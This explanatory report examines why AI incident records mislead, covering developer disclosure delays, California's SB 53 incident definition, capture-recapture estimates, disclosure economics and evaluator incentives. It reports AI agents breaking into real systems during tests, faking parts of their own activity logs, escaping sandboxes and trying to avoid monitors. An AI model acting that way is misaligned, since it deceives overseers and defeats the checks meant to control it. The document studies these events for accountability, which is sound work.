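Irregular, the security company that had built Anthropic's faulty tests, also worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from all four developers had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular said that the breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

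Anthropic published its account on 30 July. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed theirs by the time Google confirmed, in September, that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Anyone who checked the public record in early September would have seen incidents at three developers and none at Google. They might have concluded that Google had better models or safeguards, when the companies differed only in what they had published.

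Companies can have good reasons to delay disclosure, such as warning victims first or getting the facts right. Anthropic later withdrew some of its July statements about what its models believed, and said they resulted partly from its wish to publish quickly. Companies may also have a commercial interest in staying silent. Whatever the reason, silence during those weeks was weak evidence that no incident had occurred.

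Before July, four developers had no reported incidents, but all four had relied on the same contractor's test environments. One undiscovered fault in those environments could explain all four clean records, so the records are not independent evidence that nothing went wrong.

OpenAI continued to find and disclose older events. It published six more incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and another four in October. OpenAI rated two of the October incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), so even severe incidents are evidently not always detected early.

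### Definitions decide the count

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
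- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so the definition's clause on deception is the closest fit. Mission Local notes that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests doesn't apply. But to qualify, the event must also have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

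Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident as the bill moved through the legislature. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists, among other changes, limiting some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. New York has since adopted California's definition in its own law.

A high reporting threshold may help officials avoid missing important events among thousands of reports of minor ones, but it also makes an empty register less informative. The Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and California's register could be empty even after hundreds of AI agents had broken into another company. Events above the threshold may also go unreported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the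 law.

The verdicts on these events would differ under other definitions. In this table, only California's ruling on the Hugging Face attack is an official decision. The other verdicts are interpretations of the definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack | A failed attempt to escape a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Not reportable, according to the state | Almost never |
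| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Actual harm, including harm to property | Probably an incident | Not an incident |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Alleged harm or near harm | An incident | An incident if harm came close |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public collection | A disruptive event that "becomes public" and causes or may cause harm | An incident once published | Only if published and potentially harmful |

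Under the AIAAIC definition, an event must be made public to count as an incident. This is sensible for a collection that relies on public sources, but it means a lack of entries for a company cannot show that nothing happened there.

People who agree on what an incident is can still disagree about how many occurred. Anthropic's July report described one misunderstanding with a contractor, three incidents, six test runs and 15 systems that ran the malicious package. In one of the runs, the model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses or other targets. A headline could use any of these numbers. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not yet resolved whether a repeated failure is one incident or many.

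*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, gave the largest count so far. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping from sandboxes, trying to avoid monitors and hijacking websites.

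That number is consistent with Anthropic's four because it covers more than one company and includes failed attempts. Some cases came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most cases were not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not otherwise complete. At that rate, a company would reach 10,000 incidents after about 670,000 runs. Companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a large total partly reflects how much they test.

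*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains why raw incident counts mislead. A count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how likely each use is to cause harm. If the count doubles, any one of the three may have doubled. A developer that starts searching its logs for incidents can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't, even if its models are safer.

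Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for American cases. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a single entry can describe many conversations. The true number can't be smaller than the number recorded, so Mengesha and colleagues treat such totals as lower bounds, but a lack of entries doesn't limit how high the true number could be.

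### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

The overlap between two searches can show roughly how much both have missed, as in the earlier example of two teams that found 20 and 15 flaws. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals in one catch and seeing how many of them turn up in the next. If one search finds a incidents, another finds b, and m appear in both, the estimated total is a × b / m.

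Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its search of 481 million transcripts found the same three and one more. The two searches did not meet the formula's conditions, so its estimate of four incidents in total (3 × 4 / 3 = 4) does not provide reassurance that none remain to be found.

The method assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But Anthropic ran both searches, and both used AI to look for signs of internet access. By the time of the wide search, its staff also knew what the four incidents looked like. Suppose there were ten incidents, and only four left obvious web addresses in the transcripts. Two searches for web addresses would both find the same four. Because the searches agreed perfectly, the formula would estimate a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 incidents and miss the other six.

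The estimate also requires that both searches could have found every incident. The July search could not have found the fourth incident, because it never reached that transcript. With numbers this small, even two independent searches would give only a rough estimate.

Searches that cover different tests cause the opposite error. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that UK AISI had documented 19 actions by Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These came from UK AISI's own tests, which Anthropic's account of its four incidents excluded. The two lists therefore have no overlap, and the formula would divide by zero. If one event had appeared on both lists, the formula would give 4 × 19 / 1 = 76, which would mostly reflect who had run which tests. The lists also count different things, since one incident can involve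 many actions.

The wide search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which at least provides a test of its detection rate. But a search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that low by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, the search would be expected to have missed another four or five incidents. The detection rate for unknown incidents could be even lower if knowing about the four helped Anthropic find them again.

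Victims offer a more independent check, since they use different records and don't know what the developer has found. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, but this is only weak evidence that victims often miss such intrusions. Even if victims noticed three-quarters of all intrusions, there would be a 6% chance that both of these would miss theirs. Developers and researchers could learn more by matching test transcripts against records that someone else compiled for another purpose, such as PyPI's list of removed packages.

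Public health researchers have used this approach where they have several independent records. In a 2006 study, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared the official American survey of workplace injuries and illnesses with other records for Michigan, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61% of the cases that appeared in at least one source. When they used capture-recapture to allow for cases missing from every source, the figure rose to as much as 68%. The law had required employers to record injuries for decades, but this duty alone had not produced a complete count.

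### Underreporting in drug safety

Medical researchers have measured the gap between events and reports more thoroughly. Doctors in many countries are supposed to tell a regulator when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. Researchers test how often this happens by looking for side effects in other sources, such as hospital records, and checking how many were reported to the regulator. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

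Doctors often fail to report even serious side effects. In some studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for serious ones. In a group of hospital studies, the median for serious side effects was 95%.

At a reporting rate of 6%, the absence of reports would lower the 20% estimate in the earlier example only to 19%. No one has measured the corresponding rate for AI, which could be higher or lower. A doctor may not realise that a drug caused a patient's symptoms, whereas an AI developer often has a complete record of what its model did. Anthropic's one-day search shows how much a developer can find in such records.

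But that advantage applies only where a developer keeps the records and reads them. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer normally has no logs to search. Sidhu and colleagues add that some other high-risk industries have a widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, but AI does not. A near miss can reveal a fault before the fault does any harm, as the agents' messages in May might have done at OpenAI. If nobody collects such warnings, an AI system can have a clean record and still have a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

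## Why developers may gain from not testing or not telling

A developer usually knows much more than outsiders about how its models performed in tests, and it decides which results to publish. This advantage would matter less if outsiders treated silence as a bad sign. Economists have studied when outsiders should do so, using examples such as apples and company accounts. The same reasoning applies when a developer decides whether to test for a dangerous capability and whether to publish what it finds.

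### Why silence should give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, but can leave the box unlabelled. A seller with 100 apples will label the box, because buyers will then pay for 100. An unlabelled box now holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 apples gains from a label too. The same is true for 98 apples, then 97, until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to label it. Buyers can therefore assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this process unravelling.

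In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds, so he gains nothing by withholding it. If AI developers were in this position, the one with the safest model would publish its results, then the next safest would, and so on, without a regulator having to order it.

The argument depends on five premises:

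1. Everyone knows that the developer has a result.
2. The developer can prove the result at little cost.
3. It can't lie.
4. Everyone agrees on which results are better.
5. The audience assumes the worst about silence.

All five are doubtful for absence claims. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. Milgrom notes that buyers would need to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." This statement is itself an absence claim, so no published document could prove it, though a leaked memo could refute it.

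A clean result is also harder to prove than a simple count, because readers need to know how hard the testers looked. Publishing those details can help attackers. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to reserve detailed risk scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Even a modest cost of publishing stops the unravelling before every seller discloses. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows that a seller publishes only if the result exceeds what buyers would assume from silence by more than that cost. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and publishing costs 0.1, sellers withhold the worst fifth of results.

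A ban on lying helps only a little, since "our tests found no evidence of danger" is true even if the tests were weak. People also disagree about what counts as good news. A regulator may be alarmed that a model can break into hardened software, while an investor may be impressed. Finally, institutions often accept claims that a danger is absent after only a cursory search, instead of assuming the worst.

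### How a bad result can hide among missing ones

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, examined what happens when the first premise fails. In their models, a company may or may not have a result, and it can't prove that it has none. A company with a bad result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no result.

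Suppose the quality of each developer's model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A developer has a test result with probability q, and the result reveals the quality exactly. Outsiders rate a silent developer at the average quality of all silent developers, T. A developer with a result publishes it if it is above T and otherwise stays silent.

The silent group then contains a fraction 1 − q of all developers who have no result, with an average quality of 1/2, and a fraction qT who are hiding one, with an average of T/2. The average for the whole group is

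T = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

This rearranges to qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, which has the solution

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

At q = 0.75, T is 1/3. A quarter of developers have no result, and another quarter have a result in the worst third of the range and hide it. A developer with a quality of 0.05 gets a rating of 0.33 by saying nothing.

| Developers with a result | Results they hide | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers hiding a bad result |
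|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | Worst third | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | Worst sixth | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

Outsiders in this model are right on average because they discount silence by the correct amount. But they overrate the worst AI systems and underrate the untested ones, whose true average is 0.5. The problem also shrinks slowly as more developers have results. Even when only one developer in a hundred lacks a result, the others can hide the worst 9% of theirs.

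The example assumes that whether a developer has a result is unrelated to how good its model is. If developers skip tests they expect to go badly, the untested models will be worse than average, and outsiders should be more suspicious of silence than the formula implies.

Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug trials better than earnings forecasts, because trTrial results arrive at unpredictable times, while a company almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. AI developers may be in either position. If a developer's safety policy promises a particular test, outsiders can assume that the developer has the result, but they can't assume this about a test that nobody required.

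Outside discoveries sometimes lead companies to reveal information they had withheld. In Kwon's example, a company responds to bad news by releasing information to show that things are not as bad as investors feared. Similarly, if an AI developer answered an outsider's discovery with an old test result, readers would learn that it had withheld that result.

### A duty to disclose and a duty to test

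An obvious remedy, a law that makes developers publish every result they have, can reduce testing, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can run a test knowing that it may keep a bad result quiet. A duty to disclose removes that option, so the test is worth less to the firm.

In the earlier example, at q = 0.75, a developer that tests its model gets a rating of 1/3 if the result is in the worst third and an average of 2/3 otherwise, for an overall average of 5/9. A developer that doesn't test gets 1/3, so testing raises the average rating by 2/9.

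Now suppose an enforceable law makes developers publish every test result. A developer that publishes nothing must then have no result, so outsiders rate it at 1/2. A developer that tests also gets an average rating of 1/2, so it gains nothing from testing, and any cost will deter it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing keeps some value because a firm that knows its product's risk can choose a better price. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reach the paradoxical conclusion that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

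Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more but publish only the good results. That can be enough for an ordinary product, since good results encourage people to buy something they would wrongly have avoided. But much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never bought the product, and they need the bad results most.

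A better argument for letting developers keep results private is that they can fix a flaw without announcing it. Polinsky and Shavell leave this out because firms in their model choose how much care to take before they learn the risk. If developers reliably fixed the flaws they found, some secrecy might be worth tolerating to get more testing.

An earlier paper by one of the same economists, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to a duty to disclose. It found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that society benefits from making sellers disclose. The example shows how testing can be excessive. Developers that test gain 1/18 relative to the true average of 1/2, while those that don't lose 1/6. Three times as many developers test as don't, so the gains and losses cancel out. Developers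 would be paying for tests that only move credit from one developer to another. This objection is weaker if the tests also lead to safer models.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers seem likely to have this advantage, since staff who use a model every day may already suspect what a formal test would show.

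A duty to test can solve the problem by removing the option of staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also require them to disclose it. In Dye's model, a perfectly enforced duty to test raises q to 1, so outsiders can infer bad results from silence even without a duty to disclose. But enforcement has to be very good, because 99% compliance would still let developers hide the worst 9% of results.

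The regulator must also specify the right test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables last. An AI developer with a vague duty to test whether its model can help with biological weapons could comply by giving the model one attempt at each task and no tools, and would learn very little. A duty to test therefore works only if the regulator can check both that the test took place and that it had a reasonable detection rate.

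### Choosing what to run and what to publish

Developers also choose how hard their tests are. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies a seller who picks a test privately and can hide the result by claiming the test was inconclusive. Such sellers tend to favour simple pass/fail tests with a pass mark that is too low. They set it at the quality buyers assume when no result is disclosed, so any seller whose quality is higher than that passes.

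In the example with q = 0.75, the seller would choose a test that fails the worst third of models. Outsiders' estimates of quality would have the lowest average squared error if the test failed the worst 58%. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make the published information more accurate by setting a minimum standard. Their model also allows for a seller who already has private good news and may choose a harder test to prove it.

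A developer that runs several tests can choose which results to publish. Milgrom finds that when buyers can take in only a few results, a salesman shows them the most favourable ones. Buyers can allow for this if they know how many results there were, but readers of a safety report usually don't know how many tests the developer ran.

Suppose an unsafe model passes a certain kind of test 30% of the time and a safe model passes 90% of the time. A single pass cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by two-thirds. But if the developer runs five such tests independently and publishes just one pass, if there is any, an unsafe model will produce a publishable pass 83% of the time and a safe model almost always, so the published pass cuts the odds by only 17%.

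More complete documentation doesn't solve this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for summarising AI test results, but the format covers only what has been published, and the paper warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of rigorous testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to disclose selectively in model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. It suggests outside audits and independent tests as a check.

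Developers can also choose whether to report what a model does before safeguards are in place, afterwards, or both. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models to show why both results matter. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with fewer than 15%. Knowledge scores alone would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and compliance rates alone would not distinguish o1 from Gemini, although o1 would be more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so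 their knowledge scores are only a stand-in for testing those versions.

They found that OpenAI had published results from both before and after safeguards were added to o1. Anthropic had published only pre-safeguard results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only post-safeguard results for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. Anthropic's choice probably made its models look more dangerous, so this pattern doesn't show that developers always published the more flattering results. Practice has changed since early 2025. For example, OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra included some scores for a helpful-only version.

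Developers have both good and bad reasons to keep tests of their safeguards private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that publishing the details could reveal weaknesses to attackers, but also that developers may be reluctant to publish results that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, so a developer with weak safeguards can pass for one with genuine security concerns. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing results in confidence, as Anthropic did when it gave METR internal documents for a report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

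### When a warning helps a rival

In Dye's model, a developer hides results that make it look bad. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a reason for a developer to hide results that make it look advanced. Competitors who hear a warning that a model is dangerous also learn that such a model is possible, and they may speed up their research to catch up. A developer with a larger lead has more to lose, so it warns less often.

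Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory gains 3 from issuing a warning because it helps others prepare for the danger. Rivals respond to half of all warnings by speeding up, and when they do, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 1. On average, the advanced laboratory gains from warning only if preparing the warning costs less than 1, while the less advanced one gains if it costs less than 2.5. If that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the advanced laboratory warns 10% of the time and the less advanced one 25%.

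Ding's example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A developer may even gain from publishing a warning if it also works as advertising, at least where the alarming result demonstrates the model's capabilities.

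### What rewards looking

Companies often do publish bad news. Smith cites research finding that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers forecast poor results, and gives several reasons why managers might do so. They may want a reputation for openness, or fear a lawsuit if they wait. These motives are stronger for a company that expects to publish many more reports and needs people to believe them.

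Not testing can also be risky because competitors may find the problems a developer didn't look for. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that firms gain from testing each other's products if exposing a violation gets the product blocked from sale. They find that relying on competitors to test works best in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality, and that testing by a regulator can discourage firms from testing each other. The leading AI developers fit this description fairly well. But a rival usually can't see a developer's internal models or logs, and it gains much less if no regulator will act on what it finds.

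Liability can encourage developers to test, depending on what triggers it. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so ignorance is no defence. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms then have a reason to learn about risks whether or not the law makes them disclose what they learn. Firms may also want to publish unfavourable findings if this helps customers avoid accidents that the firm would have to pay for. These incentives are weaker if the harm could exceed everything the firm owns, or if victims can't show which model caused it.

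Liability can also discourage developers from publishing test results, or from testing at all, if the results would help a victim win in court. Participants in the workshop on risk modeling suggested legal protection for developers that share what they find. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that a seller may also disclose less often when damages for withholding information rise or when buyers are more likely to detect the withholding. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product the seller has said nothing about. The effect should be weaker for AI harms to people who never bought the product, because those people don't affect its price.

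European law will soon make it riskier for companies to withhold evidence in court. According to Legal 500's *Germany Product Liability*, member states must adopt the EU's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* explains that if a company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to, the court will presume that the product was defective. This makes it harder to hide a bad test result, but may have less effect when the company never ran the test.

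### What fits the record of 2025 and 2026

Simple unravelling predicts that nearly every developer will publish full results, which fits the record poorly. Even the detailed reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out how hard the testers had tried, and the models stayed on sale.

Dye's model fits those gaps better, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers had run more demanding tests and kept the results private. For example, SecureBio's harder virology test showed an improvement in o3 that OpenAI's had missed. OpenAI could have run the harder test and hidden a bad result, or it could never have run it. Limited staff time could also explain many of the gaps.

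The model leaves out whatever led developers to volunteer bad news. OpenAI might have impressed some customers by announcing that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. Anthropic seems less likely to have attracted customers by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Concern for reputation, or fear that the facts would come out anyway, seems a more likely motive. Rivals' disclosures probably mattered too, since OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records.

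There is little evidence yet on whether a duty to disclose reduces testing by AI developers. California's reporting duty covers so few events that a developer gains little by not looking for them, and Anthropic greatly expanded its search for incidents while that duty was in force. A decline in testing would also be hard to detect, because tests that are never run leave no results.

Researchers could test Dye's model more directly by comparing developers' published results with their unpublished ones. If developers hide bad news, the unpublished results should be worse on average. A complete set of internal test records, such as a court or regulator might obtain, would allow a fairer comparison than leaks would, because people mostly leak what is scandalous.

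## What evaluators gain from a clean report, and from an alarming one

Developers choose what to test and publish, but evaluators choose how thoroughly to search for problems. A careful search takes much more work than a quick one, yet if neither finds anything, the two reports may look the same. Clients and funders can also reward a clean report or an alarming one, and either can help an evaluator's career.

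### Why a flat fee rewards cursory work

Suppose that one AI model in five has a serious flaw. A careful search costs an evaluator 100 and finds an existing flaw 80% of the time, while a cursory search costs 10 and finds it 20% of the time. If neither search reports a flaw that isn't there, the careful one finds a flaw in 16% of jobs and the cursory one in 4%, so 84% of careful searches and 96% of cursory ones lead to clean reports.

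A client with one clean report can hardly tell whether the search was careful or cursory. If the client thought beforehand that the two were equally likely, the report lowers the probability of a careful search only from 50% to 47%. But a careful search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the model has the flaw from 20% to 4.8%, while a cursory one lowers it only to 16.7%.

A long record would be more revealing. Over 20 independent jobs, a careful evaluator would have a 3% chance of finding no flaws, and a cursory one would have a 44% chance. But a client who commissions four evaluations a year would need five years to collect that much evidence.

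With a flat fee, the evaluator keeps 90 more by doing cursory work. The client could offer a bonus, B, for each flaw the evaluator finds. Careful work then pays better only if

0.16B − 100 > 0.04B − 10

which means that B must exceed 750. The bonus has to be more than eight times the extra cost of careful work, because careful work produces an extra find in only 12% of jobs.

Careful work could still be worth the extra cost to the client. If a missed flaw would cause 10,000 in damage, careful work prevents 1,200 in damage on average for an extra 90. But the evaluator pays that 90, while other people get the benefit.

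Rarer flaws require larger bonuses. If only one model in 50 has the flaw, the bonus must exceed 7,500. A careful evaluator who did ten jobs a year would then earn no bonus in 85% of years, and few small organisations could afford that. Planting known flaws for the evaluator to find is a cheaper incentive, because it doesn't depend on how often real flaws occur.

Careful work is also getting more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rising computing costs and the pace of AI development were putting pressure on evaluators while models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If the cost of a careful search doubled to 200 and nothing else changed, the bonus would have to exceed 1,583.

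### Four pressures on the evaluator

Even without a bonus, an evaluator can gain or lose by finding a flaw. Careful work is worthwhile for the evaluator if the net gain is more than 750 per flaw.

The developer often pays the evaluator and can choose a different one next time. Suppose a repeat contract is worth 500, and developers drop half of the evaluators who report a flaw. Reporting a flaw then costs the evaluator 250 on average, so the bonus would have to rise from 750 to 1,000. Evaluators can see who gets hired again, so the developer needn't threaten anyone. A developer that wants to know about its flaws can reverse this pressure by rehiring the evaluators who find the most. It has less reason to do so if a flaw would delay a launch or mostly harm other people.

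An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's models. Losing that access can harm the evaluator more than losing a contract, particularly if donors support it because it can test models before release.

The evaluator may also need the developer's approval to publish. Suppose a published finding is worth 1,000 to the evaluator's reputation, but the developer blocks 40% of findings. The average finding is then worth 600, which is too little to justify careful work.

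A false clearance may come to light years later or never. An evaluator that misses a flaw risks a penalty, such as a lawsuit or the loss of its reputation. Because each extra find means one fewer miss, the penalty works like a bonus for finding flaws. But suppose the penalty is 2,000 and only one missed flaw in ten surfaces, after three years. If the evaluator discounts future losses by 10% a year, the penalty's expected cost today is about 150. For the penalty alone to make careful work pay, it would have to be about 10,000, which may be more than a small evaluator owns.

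With these invented figures, a find is worth 500 to the evaluator:

| Effect of finding a flaw | Calculation | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation from publishing it | 60% of 1,000 | +600 |
| Avoiding a later penalty for missing it | 10% of 2,000, discounted over three years | +150 |
| Losing the client | 50% of 500 | −250 |
| Total | | +500 |

Careful work pays the evaluator a total of 500, less than the 750 for cursory work. If the developer couldn't block publication, careful work would pay 900 and be the better choice. If the developer could still block publication but couldn't drop the evaluator, careful work would also pay 750, and the evaluator would have no reason to prefer either.

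None of this requires dishonesty. The evaluator in this example gains from reporting every flaw it finds, so it would report them all, but it would find few.

The calculation leaves out conscience. Many people test AI models because they worry about what the models might do, and they may search carefully even when they gain nothing by it, so it is hard to predict their behavior from incentives alone.

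### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed several of these incentives at once. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, certain plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water.

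The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

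The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
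- Engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% were. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they had reported only about one in eight. A clean audit therefore lowered the probability that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

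Auditors reported 73% of the particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some clean plants were getting less credit than they deserved. This suggests that auditors were saving effort as well as pleasing their clients, because inventing a number just under the limit took less work than measuring one.

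Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. More honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

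The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no checks, and plants could still look for a lenient auditor without random assignment. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose sharply when that pay began, but this comparison was not randomised. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and checkers would eventually start colluding.

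AI evaluations would be harder to check in this way. The Gujarat engineers could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their reading with a legal limit. If a second AI evaluator finds a flaw that the first one missed, the second may have been more honest, more skilled or luckier. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that the field lacked technical standards.

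### Rewards for raising the alarm

Paying evaluators for each flaw they find can lead them to report trivial findings instead of working carefully. With a bonus of 800 in the earlier example, an evaluator earns 28 on top of the fee for careful work and 22 for cursory work. An evaluator could instead skip the search and spend 10 writing up a harmless quirk as a flaw. If the client pays for one such report in 20, the evaluator earns 30 on average, which is more than the 28 for careful work.

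Clients can reduce the problem by defining beforehand what counts as a flaw, as Anthropic did when it set eight levels for its public jailbreak challenge. They can also pay for accuracy, as in Gujarat, where auditors earned more for matching the engineers' readings, not for reporting problems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluation organisations, opposes any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings, which would rule out both a bonus for each flaw and a bribe for a clean report.

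Publicity can reward an evaluator for an alarming report even if no one pays for it. A report that a model attacked a company is more likely to make the news than a report that 200 careful tests found nothing. An evaluator who wants attention may therefore describe a strange result from one test as if it showed how the model normally behaves.

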